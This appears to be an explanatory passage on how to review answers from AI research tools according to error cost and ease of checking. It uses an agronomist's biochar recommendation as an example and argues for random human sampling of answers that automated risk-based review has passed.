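
How easy an answer is to check determines what kind of review makes sense.

| Cost of an error | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a first literature search | Software checks everything and a person samples the results | The system shows its uncertainty and the scientist treats the answer as provisional |
| High, such as a published claim or a drug dose | Software checks everything and a person opens the source for each important claim | An expert decides before anyone acts, using separate evidence such as another method or a small trial |

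Software can confirm that the agronomist's biochar papers exist and convert the doses. She should read the passage cited for the 9% yield gain herself, because her advice depends on that figure and reading the passage takes less than a minute. It is harder to check whether the result applies to alkaline soil, and a mistake would be expensive, so she could recommend a trial on one strip of the field before the farmer pays to treat the rest.

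Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that software could make this choice, with "adaptive scrutiny" that increases with the request's risk. That would save time, but the program that rates the risk will make mistakes too, and a dangerous request that it rates as harmless would get the lightest review. People should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that passed. If they find 4 errors in 200, about 2% of the passed answers are wrong, and the laboratory can use that figure for p instead of guessing.
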